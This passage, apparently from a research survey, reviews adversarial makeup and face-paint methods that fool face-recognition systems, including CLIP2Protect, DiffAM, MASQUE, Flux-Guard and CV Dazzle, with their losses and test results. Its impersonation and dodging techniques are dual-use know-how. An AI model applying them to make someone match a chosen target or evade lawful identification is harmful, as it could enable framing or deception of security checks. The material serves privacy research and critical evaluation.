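Much of the effect survived, and the average on IRSE50 was high enough for a match. Five pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the result makes it unlikely that the attack depends entirely on the finest detail.

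Lyu and colleagues call this a physical-world experiment, but a print is a much easier test than makeup on a real face. A printer reproduces the whole altered face, including faint shading on the nose, slightly redrawn eyebrows and smoother skin. These changes can survive printing and photographing yet be too slight or intricate to paint by hand. A makeup artist would also have to work around the face's movement and shadows. *Adversarial Camouflage* avoids the problem by describing each pattern with a few values for colour, shape and angle, which a person can follow.

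Two experiments would measure much of what is only inferred here. The first is to run PSGAN's pictures through the same recognition models, which would show what success rate ordinary copied makeup reaches without an attack. Hu and colleagues included PSGAN when they compared image quality but not when they compared success rates. The second is to have an artist apply one of AMT-GAN's designs to the person in the photograph, then use the same models to score the bare face, the edited picture and the painted face.

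## Adversarial makeup from text prompts and diffusion models

AMT-GAN and 3DAM-GAN can only copy makeup from an existing photograph, and AMT-GAN must be retrained for every target person. From 2023, researchers tried to remove both limits by letting users describe the makeup in words and by building on general image generators that could be steered towards a new target without training from scratch. They still aimed to protect photographs before people post them.

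### Describing makeup in words

To follow a prompt such as "red lipstick", a program must measure how well a picture matches the text. The first of these methods used CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. One network turns pictures into embeddings, and the other turns text into embeddings. Training brought each picture's embedding close to its caption's, so the embedding of a dog photo is close to that of the words "a photo of a dog".

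A program that simply pushed a face towards the words "red lipstick" could change the whole picture. The usual remedy is to compare changes instead. Let $x$ be the original photograph and $x'$ the edited one, with $E_I$ and $E_T$ for CLIP's picture and text networks:

$$\Delta I=E_I(x')-E_I(x),\qquad \Delta T=E_T(\text{“red lipstick”})-E_T(\text{“face”})$$

$$L_{\text{dir}}=1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\|\Delta I\|\,\|\Delta T\|}$$

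This directional loss is 0 when the edit moves the picture in the same direction as the new words move the text. It ignores the size of the move, so it controls the kind of makeup but not the amount. If $\Delta T$ is (1, 0), an edit of (0.6, 0.8) and one of (0.06, 0.08) both have a loss of 0.4, although the second is a tenth the size.

### CLIP2Protect: a search guided by a prompt

*CLIP2Protect* (Shamshad, Naseer and Nandakumar, 2023) used this loss to search the latent space of StyleGAN, the face generator behind ImU. The program first uses the encoder e4e to find a latent vector for the user's photograph, but the face StyleGAN redraws from that vector is often inexact. In one example, Face++ gave the redrawn face a score of 62.38 against the original, below the service's recommended threshold of 69.10. Redrawing alone would have counted as protection here, but only because it made the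 face look like someone else's. The program therefore keeps the latent vector fixed and adjusts the generator's weights until it reproduces the photograph almost exactly, which raised the score in the example to 98.96.

The second stage looks for a nearby latent vector $w$ that minimises

$$L=L_{\text{adv}}+0.5\,L_{\text{dir}}+0.01\,L_{\text{latent}}.$$

With $G$ for the generator, the attack term is

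$$L_{\text{adv}}=\cos\big(f(G(w)),f(x)\big)-\cos\big(f(G(w)),f(x_t)\big),$$

so it rewards both moving away from the user and moving towards the target. The program computes it on three surrogate models. $L_{\text{latent}}$ is the distance from the starting vector. The search changes only StyleGAN's later layers, so that pose and face shape stay largely the same.

Increasing the weight on $L_{\text{latent}}$ improves appearance but weakens protection. At a weight of 0.5, the pictures passed for the target 31% of the time and had an FID of 11.6 (lower is better). These figures rose to 76% and 27.8 at a weight of 0.01, and to 94% and 43.2 without the term.

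The choice of prompt mattered much less. The success rate stayed between 74% and 79% across five prompts, including "tanned" and "red lipstick". The researchers' list of 40 prompts even includes "No makeup". This suggests, as with AMT-GAN's reference photographs, that much of the attack comes from changes the generator makes regardless of style.

Shamshad and colleagues also simulated a search, in which a system compares each protected photograph with pictures of 500 people and the target persons. The right person was no longer the top match in 78% of cases, but the target was the top match in only 18%. If both rates describe the same pictures, the top match was an uninvolved third person about 60% of the time. Yang and colleagues had recommended using a target who consents, to avoid matches with uninvolved people.

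### Diffusion models and DiffAM

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, a program mixes a clean picture $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step $t$ rises. At $\alpha_t=0.81$ the mixture is 0.9 times the picture plus 0.44 times the noise, and a face is still easy to see. At $\alpha_t=0.04$ it is 0.2 times the picture plus 0.98 times the noise. A network learns to predict the noise in such mixtures. To draw a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. The layout appears before the fine details.

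To edit a real photograph, a diffusion model needs a noisy version from which it would reproduce that photograph. DDIM, a way of running the model without randomness, can provide one because its steps can be reversed. The program runs these steps backwards to turn the photograph partly into noise, changes the conditions that guide the model, and then removes the noise.

*DiffAM* (2024) uses this technique to copy makeup from a reference photograph. Its researchers, at the University of Science and Technology of China, considered words too vague to specify the shade, shape and position of makeup. Their method first removes the makeup from the reference photograph $y$, guided by the texts "face with makeup" and "face without makeup". This produces a bare-faced version $\hat y$. Removing makeup is easier to specify in words than adding it, because the words don't have to say which makeup. The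 difference between the two pictures then describes this particular makeup in CLIP's embedding space:

$$\Delta I_{\text{ref}}=E_I(y)-E_I(\hat y)$$

In the second stage, the program fine-tunes another diffusion model until the user's photograph moves in the same direction. It uses the directional loss, with $\Delta I_{\text{ref}}$ in place of $\Delta T$. Since that loss does not determine the amount of makeup, the researchers added the histogram matching that AMT-GAN uses for colour. The attack term is the impersonation loss averaged over three surrogate models.

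Makeup is a fine detail, so the program adds only a little noise and leaves the rest of the face mostly intact. With 60 noise steps the pictures had an FID of 26.1, compared with 47.3 for 200 steps.

On the two sets of photographs that Hu and colleagues used for AMT-GAN, with the same four target people and thresholds, DiffAM successfully impersonated the target 78% of the time on average, compared with 65% for CLIP2Protect and 53% for AMT-GAN. The gain was largest on FaceNet with the CelebA-HQ portraits, where the impersonation rate rose from 17% for AMT-GAN to 42% for CLIP2Protect and 65% for DiffAM.

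### MASQUE: confining the edit

MASQUE, which Kwon and Zhang developed at the CISPA research centre in Germany, was designed for dodging. It takes a prompt such as "a face with red lipstick" and needs no reference photograph or target person. It uses Stable Diffusion, a widely available diffusion model that works on a compressed version of the picture.

MASQUE begins with null-text inversion, a refinement of DDIM inversion that reproduces the photograph more accurately. It then removes the noise in two parallel branches, one that reconstructs the original and one that adds the makeup. At every step, Stable Diffusion computes attention weights, which determine how strongly each word affects each position in the picture. For words in both prompts, such as "face", MASQUE reuses the weights from the reconstruction, which preserves the layout. Only the new words, "red lipstick", get new weights.

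To decide where the makeup belongs, the program compares the prompt with a list of facial regions, using a network that turns sentences into embeddings. It picks the closest region and makes a mask $\mathcal M$ for it, in this case the lips. A further loss concentrates the influence of the new words there:

$$L_{\text{edit}}=(1-\bar s)^2,\qquad s_i=\frac{a_i^{\text{new}}}{a_i^{\text{new}}+a_i^{\text{shared}}}$$

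Here $a_i^{\text{new}}$ and $a_i^{\text{shared}}$ are the attention to the new and shared words at position $i$, $s_i$ is the new words' share of that attention, and $\bar s$ is the average of $s_i$ over the mask. If the attention is 0.2 for the new words and 0.6 for the shared words throughout the mask, the new words' share is 0.25 and the loss is 0.56. Raising the share to 0.8 reduces the loss to 0.04.

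After each step, the program keeps the edited branch inside the mask and restores the reconstruction outside it:

$$z_{\text{edit}}\leftarrow\mathcal M\odot z_{\text{edit}}+(1-\mathcal M)\odot z_{\text{rec}}$$

CLIP2Protect does not limit its changes to the requested makeup, so a prompt for lipstick can also alter the skin or the background. DiffAM is more precise but transfers makeup only to the skin, mouth and eyes, so it struggled when Kwon and Zhang asked for blue eyebrows.

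### A second photograph instead of a target

An obvious way to dodge is to reduce the similarity between the edited picture and the original. Kwon and Zhang argue that this conflicts with the diffusion process, which is trying to reconstruct the original. They use a second photograph of the same person, $\tilde x$, as a guide:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=0.1\,\cos\big(f(x_p),f(\tilde x)\big)+\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_p,x)$$

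The protected picture $x_p$ must become less similar to the guide but still look like the original $x$. The user doesn't have the photograph in the searcher's database, so the guide stands in for it. The program applies this loss only in the last few of the 50 steps, when the structure of the face is settled.

The guide is practical for people who want privacy because they already have other photographs of themselves, whereas an impersonation method requires a suitable stranger. MASQUE also makes it harder to frame someone, since the user can't choose the false match. However, it doesn't address Yang and colleagues' worry that a search could return an uninvolved stranger instead of the user.

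### MASQUE's dodging results

The main test covered 100 people from each of the CelebA-HQ and VGGFace2-HQ collections. The researchers tried red lipstick, blue eyebrows and pink eye shadow, and attacked each of the four standard models with makeup computed on the other three. They ran the older methods on the same photographs. The table gives average dodging rates in percent, at a nominal FMR of 1% for verification. In identification, a dodge succeeds if the system ranks someone else first. Lower LPIPS and higher PSNR are better.

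| Method | Verification | Identification | LPIPS | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 12.4 | 17.8 | | |
| AMT-GAN | 32.1 | 39.0 | 0.342 | 19.5 |
| CLIP2Protect, impersonation version | 18.9 | 29.9 | 0.460 | 18.9 |
| CLIP2Protect, dodging version | 34.3 | 46.7 | 0.473 | 18.0 |
| DiffAM | 48.8 | 58.9 | 0.399 | 18.3 |
| TIP-IM (pixel noise) | 49.6 | 66.4 | 0.311 | 32.2 |
| MASQUE without a guide | 72.0 | 76.2 | | |
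| MASQUE with one guide | 84.9 | 85.5 | 0.294 | 25.8 |

(The printed formula for the verification rate counts scores above the threshold, which would be failed dodges. This must be a misprint, since by that count the unedited photographs would have the highest rate.)

MASQUE's 35-point lead in verification is far too large to be due to chance. Part of it arises because the test measured dodging, while AMT-GAN and DiffAM compute their makeup for impersonation. MASQUE also beat the dodging version of CLIP2Protect, a fairer comparison, by 51 points. MASQUE's images were closer to the originals than those of the other makeup methods. Its PSNR of 25.8 corresponds to a typical error of about 13 brightness levels out of 255, compared with about 31 for DiffAM.

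Kwon and Zhang measured a 45% dodging rate for CLIP2Protect on photographs from CelebA-HQ, far below the 81% average that its developers, Shamshad and colleagues, reported on the same collection. The narrower prompts probably don't explain the gap, since lipstick and eye shadow did as well as full-face styles in Shamshad and colleagues' impersonation test. The two teams also used different pairs of photographs, and dodging is easier when the photographs in a pair differ more in age or lighting. Shamshad and colleagues give no dodging rate for unedited photographs, so their results don't show whether their pairs were easier.

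A searcher may look beyond the first result. On CelebA-HQ, MASQUE kept the right person out of the top five results 81% of the time, compared with 49% for the dodging version of CLIP2Protect and 46% for DiffAM. In verification, MASQUE's dodging rate was lowest against FaceNet, at 76% on CelebA-HQ and 63% on VGGFace2-HQ.

The benefit of the guide photograph is less certain. On FaceNet and CelebA-HQ, one guide raised the verification rate from 58% to 76% in the main test, from 40% to 66% in a test with red lipstick, and only from 60% to 63% in a test with other people. In that last test, ten guides raised it to 77%. Kwon and Zhang also write that image quality degrades significantly without a guide, but they measured little difference. LPIPS was 0.303 without a guide and 0.292 with one, and in the lipstick test PSNR was marginally better without one.

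### From makeup to changing the face

Two papers from 2026 reran CLIP2Protect and DiffAM as baselines for newer impersonation methods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Flux-Guard*, found average success rates on CelebA-HQ of 62% for CLIP2Protect and 76% for DiffAM. *Adv-TGD* reports 59% and 73%. *DiffAM* itself reports 62% and 76%, so the reruns closely reproduce the original impersonation results on these portraits.

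These results are less consistent across tests on the LADN faces. Flux-Guard's retest gives 51% for CLIP2Protect and 70% for DiffAM, compared with 68% and 80% in the earlier comparison. *Adv-TGD* found 68% and 78%. Flux-Guard used the same number of LADN faces and the same target people as the earlier test, so the gap probably comes from how the researchers ran the older systems, for example which prompts or reference photographs they chose.

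*Flux-Guard* appears to reuse the 2022 figures for AMT-GAN instead of testing it again. The two sets of figures match almost to the last digit, even though the unedited CelebA-HQ photographs matched their targets on MobileFace 23.1% of the time in *Flux-Guard* and 12.7% in 2022. The AMT-GAN figures therefore come from a different sample from those for the newer methods, and the comparison is only approximate.

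The new methods did better than DiffAM. Flux-Guard averaged 86.5% on CelebA-HQ, and Adv-TGD averaged 85.9% over CelebA-HQ and another portrait collection. The papers used different photographs and target persons, so the figures don't show which method is better. They also don't show progress in makeup itself, because both methods can change much more than makeup.

Flux-Guard carries out whatever edit the user requests and hides the attack in it. Some of its examples have lipstick or pink eye shadow, but others also have purple-red hair, glasses or closed eyes. It is built on FLUX.1, a generator that learns a nearly straight path from noise to picture and so needs fewer steps. Its main addition to the attack is a weight that responds to visible damage:

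$$\omega=0.05+\frac{0.95}{1+e^{20(p-0.3)}}$$

Here $p$ measures how far the attacked picture differs from one edited without the attack. As $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the weight falls from 0.89 to 0.16, and the program's priority shifts from moving towards the target to preserving the picture. Adding this mechanism raised the success rate on FaceNet from 46.5% to 62.9%.

Adv-TGD reshapes the face itself, including the jawline and eyes. For each pair of wearer and target, it trains small additions to Stable Diffusion and leaves the main network unchanged. A mask limits the edit to the face, and a separate program writes a prompt describing the target's features. The loss also penalizes similarity to the wearer, and removing this penalty reduced impersonation success on IR152 from 91.0% to 84.6%. Dodging therefore helped impersonation here, whereas Zhou and colleagues found that the two aims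 conflicted when using pixel noise. A generator that can reshape a face may have enough freedom to achieve both.

*DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) removes the mask and lets the generator adjust the whole picture, with an average success rate of 84.9%. *Machine Pareidolia* (2026) instead edits the emotion on the face. Of the systems described here, CLIP2Protect, DiffAM and MASQUE are makeup methods. Flux-Guard treats makeup as one possible edit, and Adv-TGD and DiffAttack don't produce makeup as such.

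Reshaping a face, unlike applying lipstick, may leave friends unable to recognise the person. *Adv-TGD* reports an SSIM of 0.981, where 1 means identical structure, but computes it after pasting the face back into the photograph, so the untouched background raises the score. It would be better to test whether people who know the wearer still recognise the face.

The newer methods have also made little progress on FaceNet. In the original tests on CelebA-HQ, DiffAM succeeded against it 65% of the time. Flux-Guard and Adv-TGD both reached 63%, so their advantage comes from the other three models. FaceNet has a different design from the models used to attack it, and a searcher's system may be at least as different. The average over four models can therefore rise even if the attacks transfer no better to an unfamiliar model.

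Neither 2026 comparison includes MASQUE or measures dodging in verification. *Flux-Guard* does report that the target came first, ahead of the owner, in 58.5% of searches with Flux-Guard, 33.0% with DiffAM and 21.4% with CLIP2Protect.

### Commercial services and running time

Tests on commercial services measured confidence scores instead of attack success rates. DiffAM's pictures scored about 70 on Face++ and 50 on Aliyun for matching the target. The recommended threshold is about 69 on both services, so a typical picture would be borderline on Face++ and fail on Aliyun. On a third service, Tencent, DiffAM averaged 48.3 on one set of photographs and 38.6 on the other. CLIP2Protect's highest average on Tencent was 45.6, in a separate test.

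Kwon and Zhang used Face++ and Luxand to compare protected pictures with the owner's other photographs, which is a more useful test for privacy than comparing them with the target. MASQUE had the lowest scores on both services, but the researchers published the scores as a chart and did not report what share of pictures fell below a threshold. Flux-Guard's scores on Face++ and Aliyun, and Adv-TGD's on Face++, measure resemblance to the target.

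These methods are slow compared with AMT-GAN. Shamshad and colleagues needed about 70 seconds per picture on a powerful data-centre processor, 50 to reproduce the photograph and 20 for the attack. AMT-GAN takes less than a second per picture, but first needs roughly 13 hours of training for each target. *Adv-TGD* reports 88 seconds per picture. Kwon and Zhang describe speed as a bottleneck for MASQUE but give no time. Waiting about a minute is acceptable for one profile picture, but less so for each picture in an album of several hundred.

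### Whose faces the training data contain

Hu and colleagues attributed AMT-GAN's weaker results on men to the shortage of men in its training photographs. In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian also warn about demographic bias from large makeup datasets.

*Makeup-Guided Facial Privacy Protection via Untrained Neural Network Priors* (2024), by the CLIP2Protect team, avoids the need for a makeup dataset by fitting an untrained network to each photograph. In *Adv-TGD*'s retest, this method averaged 63%, 2 points above CLIP2Protect and 11 below DiffAM.

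CLIP2Protect and MASQUE also avoid training on makeup collections, but they inherit any imbalance in their generators' training data. *Adv-TGD* criticizes StyleGAN for its limited cultural diversity, and people also had to select the data used to train Stable Diffusion and CLIP. DiffAM still uses a makeup dataset, although its researchers say it works on men, on whom other makeup methods perform poorly.

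The only support for such claims is example pictures. *DiffAM* and the paper by Kwon and Zhang show men as well as women, but neither reports success rates by sex or skin colour. ImU's results varied greatly with skin colour, so an average over mostly light-skinned celebrities could hide a large difference in protection.

### Would the lipstick work on a real face?

CLIP2Protect, DiffAM, MASQUE, Flux-Guard and Adv-TGD were tested only on edited pictures, not on people wearing the designs. One of Kwon and Zhang's smaller experiments suggests that the visible makeup in MASQUE has very little effect, although MASQUE might seem the easiest to wear because it changes only areas where people use cosmetics.

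One experiment tested whether an upside-down copy of the original photograph could serve as the guide, with "red lipstick" as the prompt and FaceNet as the attacked model. Recognition models process upside-down faces poorly, so the copy gave the attack no useful direction. Only 6% of the resulting pictures escaped verification, compared with 4% of unedited photographs in the main test. With a separate photograph as the guide, 66% escaped.

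The prompt specified red lipstick in both cases, so the difference must come from what the attack added, presumably small changes in shape and shading. The experiment covers one prompt and 100 people, but its result is consistent with the observation that making the colour more vivid hardly changed the protection. A person who copied the lipstick from a protected picture would reproduce the colour but probably miss the changes that mislead the model.

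## Face patterns designed for privacy: CV Dazzle and Adversarial Camouflage

People photographed in the street by a surveillance camera or a stranger can't use software to add makeup to the picture, so they have to change their faces themselves. For this purpose, some designers use bold shapes instead of ordinary-looking makeup. These shapes are easier to paint than smooth shading but obvious to everyone nearby.

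### CV Dazzle and the Viola-Jones detector

The best-known designs come from CV Dazzle, which the artist Adam Harvey began in 2010 as a master's project at New York University. The name refers to the angular patterns that made it hard to judge the size and heading of warships in the First World War. Harvey explains in *CV Dazzle* that the first five looks, made with hair styling and makeup, targeted only the Viola-Jones face detector. Evading the detector a system uses also prevents recognition, because the system must find a face before it can recognise it.

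Viola-Jones is older than the neural networks now in use and works with light and dark areas. DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines* describes how it moves a window across the picture at various scales and compares the brightness of rectangles inside it. A simplified version of one such comparison is

$$d=\bar b_{\text{cheeks}}-\bar b_{\text{eyes}},$$

where $\bar b$ is the average brightness of an area. If the cheeks average 160 and the shadowed eye area 90, $d$ is 70, which is typical of a face. Dark paint that lowers the cheeks to 80 changes $d$ to −10. The detector runs 20 to 25 stages of such tests and rejects the window as soon as it fails one. A design therefore needs to spoil only one stage, but it has to do so in every window around the face.

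Harvey used a genetic algorithm to find the pictures that the detector rated as most face-like. These pictures had dark areas around the eyes, a clear nose bridge, a shadow under the nose and left-right symmetry. CV Dazzle reverses some of these light and dark areas, partly covers the nose bridge and makes the face asymmetrical.

Harvey tested the five looks on four versions of the face detector from OpenCV, a free software library. In 19 of the 20 tests, the detector found no face. Harvey used one photograph per look, with the pose and lighting of a passport picture, and warns that overhead light would change the results. One version is designed to detect faces in profile, so it might have missed these faces even without makeup.

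### What newer detectors find

Facebook's detector was already harder to fool in 2016. When Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie uploaded an example of Dazzle-style makeup for *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016), Facebook found the face and prompted the user to name the person. It missed some other faces in such makeup, but the researchers point out that a few good detections are enough to start building a model of someone's face.

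Harvey has advised against the first five looks since 2016, because recognition systems now use neural networks to find faces. In 2020, Harvey told Digital Trends that studying a detector and designing a look against it could still work on modern systems. Two looks from that year target neural networks, but Harvey's published table of results covers only the first five looks and the old detector. *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (2024) criticises CV Dazzle as theatrical and ineffective against modern detectors, and proposes subtler marks, such as ones near the brow. Its tests mainly used the same old type of detector, so they don't show that these marks work better than CV Dazzle against neural networks.

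Petrelli and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about modern detectors. Their participants walked towards a camera with thin patterned fabric pulled over their faces, a more drastic change than paint. In one software setup with the neural detector RetinaFace, the system found 409 faces in the videos of 22 bare-faced white participants and 378 when they wore fabric with a pattern of crosses. The fabric mostly failed to prevent detection, but the share of participants the system identified correctly fell from 73% to 48%.

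Newer recognition models were much better at identifying people in the same videos, which shows that a disguise can stop working from one year to the next. For white participants in fabric with a line pattern, the best setup identified 18% in the 2023 tests and 76% in the 2024 tests. Each figure is the best of many setups, so the increase for a typical system may differ.

### An undetected face and an unrecognised face

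If the detector misses a face, the system computes no embedding and has nothing to compare with a watchlist. If the system finds the face but can't match it, the operator can keep the picture and search again later with a better model. Facebook's request for a name also lets a friend supply the identity that the software couldn't find.

Face paint that prevents identification can still help a system track the wearer. Two pictures of a person in the same paint may match each other even when neither matches their passport photograph. A system could then link sightings from cameras at opposite ends of a street without identifying the person. If a later picture shows the person washing off the paint, the operator may be able to identify them in the earlier ones too.

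Members of the Dazzle Club, a group of London artists who wore CV Dazzle on public walks, checked their designs with the face detection on their phones, according to AP's *With painted faces, artists fight facial recognition tech*. If no square appeared around the face, they concluded that the design worked. Because this checks one phone's detector under one set of conditions, it is weak evidence of how a surveillance camera with a different detector would perform. It also doesn't test whether a system could recognize the face once a camera has found it.

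### A pattern made of a few numbers

*Adversarial Camouflage*, which researchers at the University of Luxembourg released in March 2026, aims to prevent face recognition but not face detection. Everyone uses the same pattern, so the user doesn't need to run software or provide a photograph, whereas Guetta and colleagues had to make a separate design for each participant in the corridor.

The pattern consists of stripes or chevrons, which *Adversarial Camouflage* describes by their width $w$, angle $a$ and colours $C$. The width must be between a sixteenth and a half of the picture's width, because many very thin stripes would be hard to paint. Eight numbers define a two-colour pattern, with one for width, one for angle and three for each colour, whereas pixel noise on a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels has 37,632 values.

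A program aligns each photograph and labels the parts of the face, so that the pattern covers only the intended regions. The researchers didn't want to rely on a small patch, because recognition models use almost the whole face. Within the chosen regions, the program blends the pattern $P$ with the photograph $x$:

$$x'=0.6\,x+0.4\,P$$

A dark stripe of brightness 50 on skin of brightness 200 produces a brightness of 140, so the digital pattern looks like translucent paint. The program then adjusts the width, angle and colours to minimise the average dodging loss over many faces, which makes the pattern more likely to work on people in general. The researchers used photographs of 1,680 people from LFW and ran each search for up to 500 steps.

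Adv-Makeup trained on several surrogate models at once, whereas the Luxembourg team optimised each pattern on a single model and then checked whether it also worked on the others. The four models were a FaceNet, two 50-layer ResNets (one of them trained on synthetic faces) and TransFace. TransFace is a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to one another. The team ran ten searches per model from random starting patterns.

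Some patterns worked better against a model than patterns optimised on that model. The best chevrons optimised on TransFace reduced correct matches on the ordinary ResNet to 53%, while the best optimised on that ResNet reduced them only to 64%. Both searches covered the same possible patterns, so the ResNet search probably stopped before finding its best one. The TransFace chevrons did transfer well, but the comparison understates how useful optimising on the attacked model could be.

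The researchers made a second set of patterns whose colours had to stay close to a fixed palette. They suggest using these in military settings, where camouflage paint wouldn't look out of place. The Luxembourg Army funded the work.

### From simulated paint to real paint

Before painting anyone, the team used GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT to redraw 92 photographs of 32 people with the patterns on their faces. As a control, they had it redraw the photographs without a pattern, and the ten recognition models still matched about 99% of these redrawn images to the right person.

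For the physical test, three painters applied the designs to 20 participants with water-based paint and paint sticks. Each design took 5 to 10 minutes. The team photographed the participants with a bare face, a random pattern, the best chevrons and a stripe pattern from the restricted palette, for a total of 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances. The table gives the percentage of same-person comparisons that each model got right, so a lower number means more successful dodging. The simulated results come from the 32 people in the redrawn photographs, and the other results come from the 20 participants.

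| Model | Bare face | Random, painted | Chevrons, simulated | Chevrons, painted | Stripes, simulated | Stripes, painted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | 100.0 | 99.0 | 16.8 | 97.2 | 65.3 | 96.7 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 99.4 | 95.7 | 31.0 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 82.9 |
| ResNet, 100 layers | 100.0 | 98.4 | 11.7 | 95.0 | 47.6 | 95.5 |
| ResNet, synthetic faces (IDiff-Face) | 98.6 | 90.7 | 36.5 | 78.7 | 72.3 | 77.6 |
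| ResNet, synthetic faces (SFace) | 98.9 | 90.2 | 4.1 | 68.0 | 60.2 | 67.7 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 98.6 | 90.0 | 3.5 | 55.3 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 99.5 | 90.8 | 16.2 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 62.3 |
| SwinFace (transformer) | 99.7 | 98.5 | 48.7 | 94.1 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| TransFace (transformer) | 100.0 | 97.1 | 49.7 | 90.7 | 91.1 | 91.2 |
| EdgeFace (transformer) | 100.0 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 94.4 | 80.8 | 94.9 |
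| Average | 99.5 | 94.9 | 26.2 | 80.2 | 69.3 | 82.8 |

The painted chevrons fooled the models in about 20% of comparisons on average, compared with 5% for the random pattern, so the optimisation helped. In the simulation, however, the chevrons succeeded 74% of the time. They also beat the stripes by 43 percentage points in the simulation, but by less than 3 when painted.

The researchers write that the simulation generally ranks patterns and models correctly, but it ranked some models very badly. The ResNets with 18 and 100 layers were among the five models that the simulated chevrons fooled most often, yet they were the two most accurate models on the painted chevrons. A designer who relied on the simulation would have expected the pattern to work especially well against these two models, which the painted version almost never fooled.

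Part of the gap may come from the image generator, which might change the face more when it adds a pattern. The control pictures had no pattern, so they don't test this. The random pattern was also more effective in the generated pictures, where the models matched 88% of faces, than in paint. Recognition was also easier in the photographs of the painted participants because they were clearer and more evenly lit than pictures from the web. Adding the same patterns digitally to the participants' own bare-faced photographs would separate the effects of the paint and the photography.

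The success rate also depends on the threshold, which the team set for each model on the day, using the participants' bare faces. In such good conditions, many thresholds may work equally well. For example, if no two strangers score above 0.25 and no two bare-faced pictures of one person score below 0.55, any threshold between these values makes no mistakes on bare faces. But a painted face that scores 0.40 would count as a match at a threshold of 0.30 and as a dodge at 0.50. The paint moved typical scores noticeably towards the thresholds, so the success rate could be considerably higher on a stricter system.

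Several participants said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing a computed pattern. The researchers suspect the cause is a strict matching threshold. This is weak evidence about how the patterns would work against surveillance cameras, because Face ID uses an infrared depth camera and paint can look different in infrared.

### Simple shapes as instructions

A painter can check a stripe with a ruler and a colour sample. Smooth shading is harder to copy because it has no edges to measure and its colour changes gradually. To correct such shading, the cosmetology students in ImU needed pictures showing how their work differed from the design. The Luxembourg painters finished in minutes and became faster with practice, but nobody tested whether participants could paint themselves in a mirror.

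To test whether the designs tolerate small mistakes, the researchers digitally made slight changes to each pattern's width, angle and colours. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on seven of the ten models. However, they shifted the colours by at most 4 levels out of 255, and a paint stick could easily differ from the on-screen colour by more than that. They also kept the edges perfectly straight.

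In the painted test, the stripes, which used a restricted palette, did almost as well as the unrestricted chevrons. Exact colours may therefore matter less than the layout, but the two designs also differ in shape, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of colour.

### Attracting human attention

The drawback of an easily copied pattern is that people notice it. The journalist Robinson Meyer wore CV Dazzle in Washington, and NHPR reports that it made him the centre of attention. One Foot Tsunami's *CV Dazzle* (2014) quotes him as writing that the makeup makes its wearer "glaringly obvious to other humans". Wilber and colleagues add that people remember distinctive faces more easily, so a witness may be able to describe the wearer long afterwards.

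Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *Face De-Identification*, argue that suspicion, attention and legal risk determine whether a physical disguise is usable, however well it fools a model. Someone trying to pass a guard would do better with the natural makeup used in the corridor test. A guard's suspicion matters less to someone who mainly fears that police will search recordings months later.

A mask would hide more of the face with less work. Harvey told Dazed that blocking recognition with a mask or bandana is fairly trivial, and that the challenge is the legal and aesthetic limits. Some cities ban masks. *Adversarial Camouflage* also acknowledges that covering the face is usually a simpler and stronger way to stay anonymous, and presents its patterns as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

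In October 2026, the Indian actor Richa Chadha advised protesters to evade face recognition by drawing extra eyes and lips or coloured patterns on their faces. The Indian Express responded in *Can makeup beat facial recognition tech?* that the Ben-Gurion study had tested computed designs and didn't show that just any unusual makeup would work. The Luxembourg test supports this caution, since the models still recognised 95% of the faces painted with the random pattern.

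### Painting faces together

The Dazzle Club wanted to be noticed. It formed in August 2019, after the owner of the King's Cross estate in London admitted to using face recognition there, and held monthly silent walks for two years. It said it aimed to draw attention to surveillance and to build trust and community. Anna Hart, a founder, told Cardiff Journalism that she saw the walks as performance rather than protest, and welcomed the awareness they raised. By that standard, a walk can succeed even if every camera recognises every participant. But being visible can have serious consequences. AP mentions reports that Russian activists were arrested over a similar face-paint protest against Moscow's cameras.

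Another criticism, from an article in Dazed, is that anti-surveillance makeup focused on individuality and creativity overlooks the fact that some people are more exposed to surveillance than others. The article contrasts this makeup with the work of Zach Blas, who combined facial data from workshop participants into masks that a whole group could wear. Harvey replies that individual experiments can lead to collective action, and that resisting mass surveillance requires both legal and technical tools.

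One painted person in a street stands out, but if twenty people wear the same stripes, a guard can't use the paint to tell them apart. Cameras remain a problem because a demonstrator may appear in many pictures and a single match can be enough. If the painted chevrons avoided a match 20% of the time and each picture were an independent attempt, a wearer photographed three times would escape recognition in every picture less than 1% of the time. Even with the FaceNet model that the chevrons evaded most often, the figure would be about 14%. Real pictures of one person aren't independent, so some wearers would do better and others worse.

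A shared pattern is also especially open to the computer scientist John Magee's objection that developers can train their systems on published designs. Harvey advised against copying the original looks and said each should be unique to its wearer.

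## Detecting makeup used to deceive face recognition

Detectors can treat any printed photograph or silicone mask as an attack, because honest users don't present these to a camera. Many honest users do wear makeup, so a detector that treated all makeup as an attack would reject a large share of them. Rathgeb and colleagues therefore designed their 2020 detector to look for signs that the person at the camera is not who they claim to be, whether or not makeup is visible in the camera image or the reference image.

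### Comparing the live face with the reference

When someone claims an identity, the system has a trusted reference picture for that identity and a live picture of the claimant. The detector computes an embedding of 512 numbers for each picture, $a$ and $b$, and then the difference vector $d=a-b$.

A recognition system also compares these embeddings, but its similarity score depends only on the length of $d$, whose square is $2-2\cos(a,b)$. The detector can also use the direction of $d$. In a toy example with three-dimensional embeddings, the difference vectors (0.6, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0) both correspond to a similarity of 0.82. If lighting and ageing mainly change the first coordinate and makeup mainly changes the second, a classifier can separate the two cases, although no threshold on the similarity score can.

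The classifier is a support vector machine (SVM), which judges a new difference vector by its distance from stored training examples $d_i$:

$$g(d)=\sum_i c_i\,e^{-\gamma\|d-d_i\|^2}+c_0$$

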